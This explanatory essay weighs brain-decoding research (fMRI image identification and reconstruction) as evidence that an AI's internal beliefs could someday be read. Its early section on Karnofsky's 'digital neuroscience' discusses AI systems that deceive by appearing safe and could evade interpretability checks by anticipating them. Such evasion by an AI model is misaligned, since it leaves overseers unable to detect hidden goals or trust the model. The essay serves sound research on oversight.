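# Decoding brains and neural networks as evidence that internal states can be read

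## The argument from reading brains to reading networks

Neural decoding means using the activity inside a brain or an artificial neural network to work out what it is processing. Neuroscientists have done this with human volunteers since the early 2000s. A person lies in a scanner and looks at pictures, and a program predicts from the scan which picture, or at least what kind of picture, the person is looking at. Artificial intelligence researchers do something similar with language models, the networks behind chatbots. A model computes many numbers as it processes a text, and researchers search these for patterns that track some property of the text, such as whether it is insulting or whether it mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

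Some people take these results as early evidence for something much more ambitious, namely that one could someday read an agent's beliefs directly, without relying on what the agent chooses to tell. Step by step, the inference looks like this:

1. Researchers can decode what a person is looking at from brain scans, even though the scans are noisy, slow and coarse.
2. They can record an artificial network completely and without noise.
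3. They have already located features inside such networks. (A feature is a property of the input, or of the system's own processing, that some part of the activity tracks.)
4. So internal states are readable, and beliefs, being internal states, should follow once there are more data and better tools.

The first three steps are claims of fact. The fourth is an extrapolation, and the difficulty is that its target changes from pictures to beliefs. In a picture experiment, the scientist chose the picture, so they know the right answer independently of the decoder and can score the decoder against it. This known answer is called ground truth. With a belief, the right answer is usually what the scientist is trying to find out.

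### Karnofsky's "digital neuroscience"

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described the hope of reading AI systems' internal states in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. He was worried about deception, because developers who test an AI system see its behaviour, and a safe system may behave just like one that is good at appearing safe. He used the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, knowing that some of the candidates are crooks. The child would be in a much better position if they could read minds. Karnofsky used the term "digital neuroscience" for research that might let developers do the equivalent with AI systems.

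He imagined several possible outcomes. In the one he called failure, networks keep getting bigger and harder to understand, and studying them remains about as hard as studying human brains. With "basic mind-reading", people can tell whether a system has internal "beliefs" that contradict its statements and whether it is pursuing a goal nobody intended. With "advanced mind-reading", they can follow the system's reasoning in detail, trace how any worrying aim arose, and make small adjustments until they can verify that no such aim remains. With "mind-writing", developers alter the network directly instead of training it further and hoping for the right result.

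Human neuroscience is at the bottom of this scale, which is odd given the argument above. Karnofsky did not base his hope on how well scientists read brains, and he feared that networks might be no easier to read.

He expected research to reach at least basic mind-reading if transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) was several decades off. If it was less than a decade off, he put the odds at around 50/50. He thought the higher grades less likely but "definitely possible". These were one informed person's guesses in 2022, when, by his account, researchers could decode only parts of AI systems, or all of very small, deliberately simplified ones.

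Karnofsky also warned that if developers scrap or penalise every system whose internal states look bad, they may end up selecting for systems whose internal states only look good. In a longer companion piece, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, he suggested using the method for testing but not for training. He reasoned that if nobody has ever penalised a system for its internal states, decoding them will probably reveal any problems, unless the system is so capable that it anticipates the test. This worry has no close counterpart in the brain-scanning experiments, because the visual cortex did not develop under pressure to fool a decoder.

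### What a brain scan records

Most of the human experiments use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity only indirectly, through changes in the blood. When the neurons in a patch of cortex become more active, they use more oxygen. Local blood flow then rises by more than the neurons need, so the amount of oxygen-depleted blood in the patch falls. The scanner detects that drop.

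Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, had 40 people do mental arithmetic in a scanner. In the regions where the BOLD signal rose, it rose by only about 0.37 per cent, while blood flow increased by 6.5 per cent and oxygen use by 3.1 per cent. The scan gives one number per moment for each voxel, a small cube of tissue. In about 40 per cent of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction from the one the signal suggested. This makes it harder to infer from a scan that a region "switched on". It is less of a problem for decoding, because a decoder only needs the pattern of signals to differ reliably between one picture and another, and the pattern can do so even where the signal has the wrong sign.

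fMRI is also coarse. According to *Functional ultrasound neuroimaging reveals mesoscopic organization of saccades*, an fMRI voxel of 1 to 1.5 cubic millimetres contains about 16,000 to 24,000 neurons. Many experiments use larger voxels. Those in the Natural Scenes Dataset, which *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time* uses, measure 1.8 millimetres along each side, so at the same density each measurement covers more than 90,000 neurons. The dataset contains scans of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs over 30 to 40 sessions. The scanner took one image of the brain every 1.6 seconds.

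Scanning faster has limited benefit because the blood response is slow. Proulx and Farivar (2026), in *BOLD response delays represent local cortical processing*, scanned six people at a resolution of one millimetre and one second, and the blood response still trailed the stimulus by about five seconds. But the slow response preserves some timing information. When they overlaid two striped patterns, the response came about 180 milliseconds later than for either pattern alone, and a decoder could distinguish the stimuli using only the delays.

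Logothetis (2012), in *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*, thought a better scanner would not fix these problems, because the limits come from the way brain circuits work. The signal may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and it does not easily separate sensory input from feedback sent down by other regions. In some recordings the blood response stayed at full strength even though the neurons had stopped firing. If he is right, then for brains the "better tools" in the fourth step of the argument cannot simply be stronger magnets.

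### What an activation is

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using other numbers called weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights stay fixed once training ends. The list a layer computes for one piece of input is called an activation, and in a large model it is thousands of numbers long.

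Activations play the same role in these experiments as voxel patterns do in brain scans. But the network's later layers compute with the activations themselves, whereas voxel values only measure a by-product of the brain's activity that can be detected from outside the skull. The brain does not use those values as input.

### Encoding models, decoders and how to score them

Researchers can link stimulus and activity in either direction. An encoding model predicts the activity from the stimulus, and a decoder predicts the stimulus, or some property of it, from the activity. Naselaris, Kay and colleagues (2011), in *Encoding and decoding in fMRI*, describe the usual way to build an encoding model. The researcher first describes each picture $s$ by a set of features $f_k(s)$, for instance how much of an edge it has at a given place and angle. The predicted response of voxel $v$ is then a weighted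 sum,

$$\hat r_v(s) = \sum_k w_{vk}\, f_k(s),$$

and the researcher fits the weights $w_{vk}$ to scans of pictures that the person has already seen. The simplest decoder runs the other way. It adds up the voxel responses with weights of its own and answers "cat" if the total passes a threshold and "dog" if it does not. AI researchers use the same device on activations and call it a probe.

The two directions are not equally informative. As Naselaris and colleagues point out, an encoding model can in principle describe everything a region does with a stimulus, while a decoder gives a partial description. It is also much easier to turn an encoding model into a decoder than the reverse. Bayes' rule does it:

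$$p(s \mid r) \propto p(r \mid s)\, p(s).$$

The encoding model gives $p(r \mid s)$, the probability of the measured activity $r$ if the person was looking at picture $s$. The other factor, $p(s)$, is the prior, or how likely that picture was before anyone looked at the scan. A strong prior can make up for a weak signal, which is useful but can mislead anyone who wants to know how much of the answer came from the brain.

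Decoding tasks vary widely in difficulty. In classification, the decoder assigns the activity to one of a few categories. Naselaris and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which David Cox and Robert Savoy trained classifiers to tell from the scan what kind of object a person was looking at, such as a bird, a chair, a teapot or a garden gnome. In identification, the decoder picks the exact item from a known set of candidates. In reconstruction, it has no candidates and must produce the content itself.

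Reconstructing what a person sees is hard because a decoder can be trained on only a small fraction of the possible images. Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*, note that even a 10 by 10 grid of black and white squares has $2^{100}$ possible patterns. In 2008, Yoichi Miyawaki and colleagues got around this by training many small decoders, each for one patch of the grid, and combining their outputs. After training on 440 random patterns, the system could reconstruct letters and geometric shapes that were not in its training data.

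A score means little without the chance level, the score that blind guessing would earn. Guessing is right half the time between two categories and once in a thousand among a thousand candidates, so a score of 50 per cent is no better than chance in the first case and far better in the second. Reconstruction has no built-in chance level, so researchers often create one by checking whether the output resembles the true picture more than it resembles another picture drawn at random. Chance is then one half.

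The score also has to come from held-out data, meaning data that played no part in fitting the decoder. With thousands of voxels to weight and far fewer examples, a decoder can fit its training data perfectly even if the scans contain no information. How much the held-out data differ from the training data matters just as much. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) gives the example of a decoder trained on responses to one photograph of a cat and one of a dog, then tested on new responses to the same two photographs. It should work in the high-level visual areas. It should also work on the retina, which doesn't sort animals into cats and dogs, because the two images make different patterns of light. Adding more photographs does not help as long as the test reuses them. Only a decoder that succeeds with *new* cats and *new* dogs supports the claim that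 the region separates the categories.

### Access to brains and access to networks

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, makes a strong case for the second step of the argument, that networks are far easier to record than brains. His essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the ways his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes the current state of brain recording.

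| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units recorded | No method captures more than 90 per cent of neurons at single-spike resolution in any organism; electrodes reach several thousand at once | All of them, for as many inputs as one likes |
| Noise | Present in every recording; fMRI adds the detour through the blood | None |
| Exact replay | No: neurons change, and the response to one and the same picture drifts over time | Yes: the same neurons, unchanged |
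| Freedom to intervene | Limited: in animals, researchers can use light to silence or drive neurons; in people, the means are much cruder | Researchers can silence, set or edit any unit or connection |

Several thousand neurons are less than one in a million of those in the cortex, which Logothetis puts at about ten billion. Olah adds that his colleagues know the strength of every connection in their networks, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not supply. He also notes that laboratories around the world can study the identical network, which neuroscientists can never do with a brain.

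Olah was still making the case in 2026, when he gave a keynote at the computational neuroscience conference Cosyne. According to an attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he told the audience that language models are easier to study than brains. He added that if researchers cannot work out the models, they probably cannot work out the brain either.

Full access may still not be enough. According to the same account, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked in 2017 whether a neuroscientist could understand a microprocessor. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated chip, whose workings engineers know completely, and the methods failed to recover how it processes information. This does not rule out what Karnofsky hopes for, since spotting a lie might take much less than understanding the whole machine. But it does mean that the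 right-hand column of the table describes an opportunity rather than a result.

In his essay, Olah similarly concedes that separating correlation from causation is one of the thorniest problems in his own work. A unit that responds to pictures of dog heads might be detecting the head, an ear, the way fur parts, or something unrelated to dogs that tends to appear in the same photographs. This ambiguity remains even though the unit's activity can be recorded without noise.

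### Three questions for the evidence

A decoder can establish that the information is there if it beats chance on held-out data of the right kind. This finding is real but limited, as the example of the cat and the dog on the retina shows.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve the word "represents" for activity that has the function of carrying information to later stages, which then use it to produce successful behaviour. A decoder is a later stage added by the researcher, so its success doesn't show whether anything inside the system uses the same signal. The most direct way to find out is to change the internal state on purpose and observe what happens to the behaviour. Olah cites a 2020 case in which Jacob Hilton and colleagues removed certain features from a game-playing network. The network became blind to one particular enemy but kept its other skills.

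Information decoded from a network may not be a belief. A belief takes a stance on whether a statement is true, and a system can hold and use information without taking such a stance. A language model that reads a story in which the Eiffel Tower stands in Rome will have the tower and the city somewhere in its activations, because it needs both to continue the story sensibly. A good decoder might recover both, along with the relation between them, but this wouldn't show where the model believes the tower is. Even Karnofsky's lowest grade of success requires telling beliefs from other information, because nobody can catch a system contradicting its beliefs without first knowing which of its internal states are beliefs.

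## Identifying which picture a person saw

The earliest of these experiments only tried to tell what kind of thing a person was looking at. Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, scanned six people as they viewed pictures of faces, houses, cats, chairs, shoes, scissors and bottles, and scrambled nonsense images. They split each person's scans into two halves and calculated the average pattern of voxel responses to each category in each half. They then compared patterns between the halves, and counted a comparison as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from one half correlated more strongly with the chair pattern from the other half than with the shoe pattern.

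They got 96 per cent of these two-way comparisons right, where guessing would get 50. When they had to pick the right category from all eight at once, they got 83 per cent right, where guessing would get 12.5. They then discarded the voxels that responded most strongly to either category in a comparison, and accuracy dropped only to 94 per cent. The information was therefore spread across the whole pattern, including the weak responses, and did not depend on a dedicated "face area" or "house area". In older data, they could also match responses to photographs with responses to line drawings of the same category, so the method probably did not rely only on the brightness or contrast of the photographs.

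Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, tried to decode the angle of the stripes a person was viewing. Neurons in the early visual areas prefer particular angles, and in monkeys those with the same preference sit together in columns less than half a millimetre wide. The voxels in this experiment measured three millimetres along each side, so each one mixed neurons of every preference. The preferences mostly cancel out, but a voxel can keep a slight bias towards some angle. Using weighted sums of the signals from 400 voxels, Kamitani and Tong could estimate which of eight angles a person was viewing, with a typical error of 18 to 31 degrees in their four subjects, compared with about 53 degrees for guessing. They suggested that irregularities in the columns cause the bias, and a simulation with irregular columns produced similar results,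 though uneven blood vessels could also contribute.

Their second experiment is more relevant to mind-reading. They overlaid two sets of stripes at right angles and told the subjects which set to watch for small changes in thickness. A decoder trained on single sets of stripes identified which set the subject was attending to in nearly 80 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The overlaid pattern was the same whichever set a subject watched, so the decoder had detected something about the person that was not in the picture. The researchers could check its answers because they had told the subjects which set to watch.

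Decoders like these can only output answers that were in their training data, so a decoder trained on eight angles cannot recognise a photograph of a dog.

### A model of each voxel

Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, got past this limit by modelling the voxels instead of the categories. They compared their task to the "pick a card, any card" trick. A person looks at one photograph from a set, and the researchers identify it from the scan, without having previously scanned that person looking at any photograph in the set.

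Both subjects were authors of the paper. Over five sessions, each looked at 1,750 greyscale photographs twice and another 120 photographs thirteen times. The first set provided the data for fitting the models, and the second provided the data for testing them. The photographs showed animals, buildings, food, people and other everyday things. Each photograph flashed on and off for one second, followed by three seconds of plain grey.

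The model is a weighted sum of features, like the encoding model described earlier, and the features come from Gabor filters. A Gabor filter is a small patch of stripes that fades out towards its rim. It gives a strong output where the picture has an edge of the same size and angle at the same place. Kay and colleagues used each filter in two versions, with the stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle, and combined the two outputs $a$ and $b$ into one feature,

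$$f = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}.$$

This measures how strong the edge is, whether it runs from light to dark or from dark to light.

For each voxel, the researchers first found roughly which part of the picture it responded to. They then covered that part with filters of five sizes. The largest size had a single position, and the smallest had a 16 by 16 grid of positions. Each position had filters at eight angles, so the 341 positions gave 2,728 features. With one more feature for overall brightness and a constant, each voxel's model had 2,730 adjustable numbers.

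Kay and colleagues had only 1,750 training pictures from which to estimate each voxel's weights. To keep the models from fitting the noise in the training scans, they started with all weights at zero and adjusted them in small steps. They held back a fifth of the training pictures and stopped when the predictions for those no longer improved. The fitted weights describe what a voxel responds to. For example, one voxel in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responded to fine detail at almost any angle in an area just below the middle of the left half of the view.

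To identify which photograph a person saw, the researchers used the models to predict the activity that each of the 120 test photographs should produce, then picked the photograph whose prediction correlated best with the measured scan. They used 500 of the roughly 5,000 voxels, favouring those whose models predicted best. They chose 500 because that number gave the best identification scores, which may have inflated the results slightly.

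### A toy example

Suppose there are only four voxels. Voxel 1 responds to vertical edges on the left, voxel 2 to horizontal edges in the middle, voxel 3 to fine detail on the right and voxel 4 to large, blurry shapes. The candidates are photographs of a fence, a lake and a gate. While the person looks at one of them, the scanner records the values in the first row.

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Voxel 4 | Correlation with the scan |
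|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured scan | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | |
| Prediction for the fence | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Prediction for the lake | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Prediction for the gate | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |

The first step in computing the correlation for the fence is to subtract the average from each list, which is 1.5 in both cases. The scan becomes (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5) and the prediction becomes (2.5, −1.5, 0.5, −1.5). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 7. Dividing by $\sqrt{5 \times 11}$, where 5 and 11 are the sums of squares of the two lists, gives 0.94. The fence has the highest correlation, so it is the answer. Doubling every value in the scan would not change the correlation, because it depends only on the pattern.

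The method cannot answer "none of these", because some candidate always has the highest correlation. If the person saw a photograph of a fence and that photograph is removed from the list of candidates, the method matches the same scan to the photograph of a gate instead. Researchers could set a minimum correlation below which the method gives no answer, but Kay and colleagues did not need one because the right photograph was always on the list.

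### How often the choice was right

Kay and colleagues identified 110 of the 120 photographs (92 per cent) for the first subject and 86 (72 per cent) for the second. Random guessing would get about one right. The scans were averaged over thirteen viewings of each photograph; with single viewings, the rates were 51 and 32 per cent. Kay and colleagues attributed the difference between the subjects to noise in the measurements.

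The models also remained accurate over time. About two months later, the first subject looked at 120 new photographs, and the same models identified 82 per cent of them. A year after that, they identified all 12 photographs in a final set.

Kay and colleagues also tried to identify the photographs without the voxel models. They took each test scan, found the training photograph that had produced the most similar scan, and then chose the test photograph that looked most like it. At best, this got 7 of the 120 right. They also tested a simpler model that kept the place and size of the region each voxel responded to but ignored the angle and fineness of the edges. It averaged 55 per cent across the two subjects, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. Knowing only roughly where each photograph has strong light or contrast is therefore enough to pick the right one more than half the time.

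Longer lists are harder, because every extra candidate is another chance for a wrong picture to match the scan by luck. For a given scan, let $h$ be the share of random photographs whose predicted activity matches the scan better than the prediction for the right one does. With $s$ candidates in total, the right photograph comes out on top with probability

$$(1-h)^{s-1}.$$

For the first subject, the identification rate fell from 92 per cent with 100 candidates to 82 per cent with 1,000. If all the scans had been equally clear, the first rate would imply an $h$ of about 0.0008, and the second would have been about 43 per cent. The scans must therefore have varied a lot in quality. Most were so clear that hundreds of extra candidates made little difference, and a few were poor enough to be matched to the wrong picture even with a short list.

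Kay and colleagues used the same formula to estimate that the first subject's rate would stay above 10 per cent up to about 200 billion candidates. By their count, this was more than 100 times the number of images Google had indexed in 2007. They obtained this figure by smoothing the distribution of correlations for 999 photographs and estimating its far tail. The method worked when they checked it on a set of six million images, but 200 billion is more than 30,000 times larger. In the noisiest condition, single viewings by the second subject, the estimated rate falls to 10 per cent at about 3,000 candidates.

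The extra candidates were also random photographs. When the method chose wrongly, it tended to choose a photograph that looked like the right one. A thousand photographs of similar fences would probably be much harder to tell apart than a thousand assorted scenes, so the difficulty of the task depends on how similar the candidates are as well as how many there are.

### How much a correct choice conveys

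Picking the right photograph out of 120 takes very little information, far less than reconstructing what the person saw. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A correct choice among $N$ equally likely candidates conveys $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 6.9 bits for 120 photographs, so seven well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the right one. For comparison, specifying an arbitrary 10 by 10 grid of black and white squares takes 100 bits, and these photographs were 500 by 500 pixels in shades of grey.

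If some of the choices are wrong, a choice conveys less on average. When a fraction $P$ of the choices is correct, the information per choice is

$$I = \log_2 N - H(P) - (1-P)\log_2(N-1).$$

The first term is the maximum, and the other two subtract the uncertainty left by errors. The second, $H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$, is the uncertainty about whether the choice is right. The third is the uncertainty about which other candidate is right when the choice is wrong. $I$ equals $\log_2 N$ if every choice is right, and zero at chance level, where $P = 1/N$. The formula comes from work on brain-computer interfaces, which let people with severe paralysis select letters or commands through brain signals. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* uses it for a system with ten targets. Thompson, Blain-Moraes and Huggins (2013) reviewed such devices in *Performance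 assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* and recommended measures of this type because accuracy alone is misleading when devices offer different numbers of options.

Applied to the experiments above, the formula gives these values:

| Task | Candidates | Correct | Maximum (bits) | Conveyed per choice (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 8 | 83% | 3.0 | 1.9 |
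| Which stripes the person attended to | 2 | about 80% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Photograph, subject 1, averaged scans | 120 | 92% | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Photograph, subject 2, averaged scans | 120 | 72% | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Photograph, subject 1, single viewing | 120 | 51% | 6.9 | 2.6 |
| Photograph, subject 2, single viewing | 120 | 32% | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Photograph, subject 1, averaged scans | 1,000 | 82% | 10.0 | 7.5 |

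Getting 82 per cent right with 1,000 candidates conveys more information than getting 92 per cent right with 120, so the percentages alone would rank these results in the wrong order. The attention result, nearly 80 per cent, amounts to less than a third of a bit from a 16-second trial.

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across the wrong candidates. In the photograph experiment, most wrong choices looked similar to the correct picture, so even they gave some information about the picture, and the true values are probably somewhat higher. More importantly, the table measures only the information in the choice, which may be less than the scan contains. With 120 candidates, the score cannot exceed 6.9 bits, however much information is in the scan.

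Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, proposed an estimate without this ceiling. They treat the decoder as giving each candidate a score. The scores of the wrong candidates follow a standard bell curve centred on zero, and the score of the right one follows a bell curve centred on $\sqrt{2I}$. The decoder makes a mistake whenever one of the $k-1$ wrong candidates gets the top score, which happens with probability

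$$e = 1 - \int \phi\!\left(z-\sqrt{2I}\right)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of it below $z$. Given the error rate, one can solve for $I$ (the result is in natural units, each worth about 1.44 bits). For the first subject's averaged scans, this gives about 12 bits with 120 candidates and about 13 with 1,000, so the estimate hardly depends on the length of the list. It does depend on a near-ideal decoder and on signals with many independent dimensions. Even 13 bits would only be enough to single out one picture among about 8,000.

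### New pictures from a known list

The best evidence from the 2008 experiment is that identification worked for photographs that weren't used to fit the models. The voxel models had captured a general rule for how these areas respond to a picture, and the rule still held more than a year later. Identification also works with less scanning and without these particular filters. Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity*, improved the predictions by having a program learn the features from unlabelled images. Zuiderbaan, Harvey and Dumoulin (2017), in *Image identification from brain activity using the population receptive field model*, used a model with a few parameters that researchers can estimate from half an hour of scanning.

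But the rule is based on edges and contrast, and nothing in the model represents what a photograph depicts or what the person thinks of it. Kay and colleagues found that their model did poorly in V4, a later visual area, and most of the voxels they used were in V1. The researchers also knew which photograph the person had seen, both when they fitted the models and when they scored the answers. To identify a belief in the same way, they would need a list of candidate beliefs, a rule for predicting brain activity from each one, and many cases in which they already knew what the person believed, so that they could fit the rule.

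The list of 120 photographs makes identification much easier. In terms of Bayes' rule, it is a prior that gives each photograph a probability of 1/120 and every other picture a probability of zero, so the scan data only need to distinguish among those 120. Without a list, the prior has to come from another source, and later experiments used an image generator.

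## Reconstructing the picture with an image generator

To reconstruct a picture without a list of candidates, a program has to search among all possible pictures for one that does well on both factors in Bayes' rule, the fit to the scan, $p(r \mid s)$, and the prior, $p(s)$. For the fit, *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network*, a study of encoding models, uses a bell curve, which in its standard form is

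$$p(r \mid s) \propto \exp\!\left\{-\tfrac12\,(r-\hat r(s))^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\hat r(s))\right\}.$$

Here $\hat r(s)$ is the scan that the encoding model predicts for the picture, and $\Sigma$ describes the noise in the voxels. A picture is less probable the further its predicted scan is from the measured one, and mismatches in noisy voxels count for less.

Many different pictures fit a scan about equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior $p(s)$. Natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images, and *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that a prior favouring them can resolve ambiguities and remove noise. But the prior can also outweigh the evidence from the scan. Suppose a person looks at a blue apple, and the scan fits a blue apple three times better than a red one. If red apples are a hundred times more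 probable under the prior, a red apple is still about 33 times more probable after the scan is taken into account, and the reconstruction shows the wrong colour.

### Early reconstructions

For their 10 by 10 grids, Miyawaki, Uchida and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Image Reconstruction from Human Brain Activity*, used no prior over images at all. Their small decoders covered overlapping blocks of one, two and four squares, and each predicted the contrast of its block from voxels in V1 and the neighbouring area V2. The reconstruction at position $x$ was a weighted sum,

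$$\hat I(x \mid r) = \sum_m \lambda_m\, C_m(r)\, \varphi_m(x),$$

where $\varphi_m$ marks the squares in block $m$, $C_m(r)$ is the predicted contrast and $\lambda_m$ is a fitted weight. For letters and geometric shapes, the reconstructions had an average correlation of 0.68 with the true image in one subject and 0.62 in the other. They looked like patchy grey grids, so anyone could see where the decoders had failed.

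Photographs are too complicated for this approach. In *Bayesian Reconstruction of Natural Images from Human Brain Activity* (2009), Naselaris and colleagues combined two encoding models with a prior. One model predicted how early visual areas respond to a picture's structure, and the other how areas further forward respond to its meaning. The prior was a large set of photographs, and the decoder selected the most probable one.

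Nishimoto and colleagues (2011), in *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies*, similarly reconstructed film clips from brain activity. Oxford University Press's *Reconstructing Brain Activity* lists the steps. The researchers scanned people watching hours of film trailers and fitted an encoding model to each of several thousand points in the brain. They then collected about 18 million seconds of random video and predicted the brain activity each clip should produce. For a new scan, they averaged the 100 clips whose predicted activity matched it best.

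All the visual detail in these reconstructions came from other people's videos, and the scan only determined which ones to combine. Averaging blurred everything the 100 clips didn't have in common, so the blur was a useful but rough indication of what the scan had not determined, but modern generators remove it.

### From scan to features to picture

Most current methods have two parts, which Kamitani and colleagues call a translator and a generator. Researchers run every training photograph through a pretrained network and record the network's activations as features that describe the photograph. They then train the translator to predict these features from the brain scan. Given a new scan, the translator predicts the features of the unknown picture, and the generator produces a picture to match them.

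Many methods use features from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and a suitable caption similar vectors. The generator is usually a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, each guided by the predicted features. Training on a huge number of images gives the model a generative prior, so it produces a realistic picture even when the features are wrong or vague. Unlike $p(s)$ in the formula, this prior has no value that can be looked up for a given picture, which makes it hard to work out how much of the result came from the scan.

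Most of these methods train on the Natural Scenes Dataset. Its photographs come from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with captions and labels for 80 kinds of object. Each of the eight participants saw about 9,000 photographs that no other participant saw, plus up to 1,000 that all of them saw. Researchers usually train on the unshared photographs, test on the shared ones, and report averages for the four participants who completed all 40 hours of scanning.

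### Brain-IT

In *Brain-IT*, Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2025) tried to make reconstructions more faithful, because they thought earlier ones were often attractive but wrong. They also wanted to use less data from each new person, which is difficult because voxels in different brains do not correspond one to one.

Beliy and colleagues grouped voxels by function, whichever brain they came from. An earlier encoding model had learned a vector for each voxel that summarises what the voxel responds to, such as fine detail in one corner or the general content of the scene. They put voxels with similar vectors in the same cluster, which reduced each person's roughly 40,000 voxels to 128 clusters that all participants share. For every scan, the system combines the activity within each cluster into one list of 512 numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, then combines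 information across clusters and predicts features for particular places in the picture.

The system makes these predictions in two branches. The low-level branch predicts features from VGG, an object-recognition network, at several layers that preserve edges, colours and textures. To turn these into an image, Beliy and colleagues take an untrained image-producing network and adjust it over 2,000 rounds until its output's features nearly match the predicted ones. The result is a coarse picture of 112 by 112 pixels. The semantic branch predicts 256 CLIP vectors that describe the content of different parts of the scene. The diffusion model starts from the coarse picture with some noise added, and the CLIP vectors guide it.

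A second diffusion model then smooths textures and corrects faces. In one example it improved a cat's eyes. Improvements like this make the picture more realistic, but they draw on what the generator has learned about cats in general.

Beliy and colleagues scored the results in several ways. Pixel correlation compares the reconstruction with the true photograph point by point. Two-way identification compares their features, and the chance level is again one half. *NeuroFlow* (2026) defines a correct identification as one where the true photograph's features are closer to those of its own reconstruction than to those of a randomly chosen reconstruction. The features can come from CLIP or from Inception, an object-recognition network. Other common measures include SSIM, which compares local brightness and structure, and the distance between the two pictures' features in a network such as EfficientNet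 or SwAV.

The table compares Brain-IT with MindEye2, a leading method from 2024.

| Method | Scans of the person | Pixel correlation | Two-way, Inception | Two-way, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEye2 | 40 hours | 0.322 | 95.4% | 93.0% |
| Brain-IT | 40 hours | 0.386 | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| MindEye2 | 1 hour | 0.195 | 81.2% | 79.2% |
| Brain-IT | 1 hour | 0.331 | 94.4% | 93.0% |

With one hour of scans from a new person, Brain-IT does about as well as MindEye2 does with 40. In one participant, 15 minutes were enough for a CLIP score of 91.3 per cent. But most of the system is learned from long recordings of other people, and its training also includes about 120,000 extra photographs paired with scans predicted by an encoding model. It uses the new person's scans mainly to learn what each of their voxels does.

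Beliy and colleagues also tested the branches separately. The low-level branch alone reached a pixel correlation of 0.438, better than the full system's 0.386, but its CLIP score was only 85.8 per cent. Adding the semantic branch and the diffusion model made the content easier to recognise but the pixels less similar to the original. In some failures, the system got the content right but the layout wrong, or the reverse.

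### Decoding through text

In *Seeing Through the Brain*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present PRISM, which turns a brain scan into a written description and then generates a picture from that description. They had first compared scans with the features of several pretrained networks, using a measure that is high when pictures with similar scans also have similar features. The measure was 0.56 for T5, a language model given only captions, 0.37 for CLIP's picture features and 0.18 for a network that classifies photographs. Huang and colleagues suggest that people attend to the meaning of a picture more than to its pixels. But captions mostly name the main objects in a scene, and activity in the later visual areas also depends on those objects, so T5 could score higher even if the brain stores nothing like a caption.

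PRISM is trained on descriptions from a model that handles both images and text. The model describes each photograph as a list of objects, with their attributes and locations, plus a background. PRISM learns to predict such a list from the scan. A diffusion model then generates the objects separately, places them and blends them into the background. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as turning a grey, tiger-striped cat into a tiger. An automatic search for what the descriptions should emphasise arrived at "spatial layout".

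Huang and colleagues also tested whether the reconstructions preserved facts about the original photographs by having a model answer questions about the photographs using only the reconstructions. It answered 60.5 per cent correctly for PRISM and 57.7 per cent for MindEye2. The answering model may have caused some of the errors, but PRISM's CLIP score of 94.7 per cent on the same dataset doesn't mean that 94.7 per cent of the details are right. A short description doesn't specify most of a picture, so the generator has to invent the rest.

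### The spurious-reconstruction critique

Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues argued in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) that such results can be largely an illusion. They examined two 2023 methods that combine CLIP text features with diffusion models, one by Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto and the other, Brain-Diffuser, by Furkan Ozcelik and Rufin VanRullen. They compared these with iCNN, an older method that adjusts an image until its VGG features match those predicted from the scan.

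Both newer methods captured the general content of photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Shirakawa and colleagues then trained and tested them on Deeprecon, where the test photographs belong to different categories from the training photographs and the test also includes simple geometric shapes that are absent from training. The newer methods did much worse on Deeprecon. Given scans of people looking at the shapes, they produced realistic pictures that looked nothing like the shapes. iCNN gave recognisable results on both datasets.

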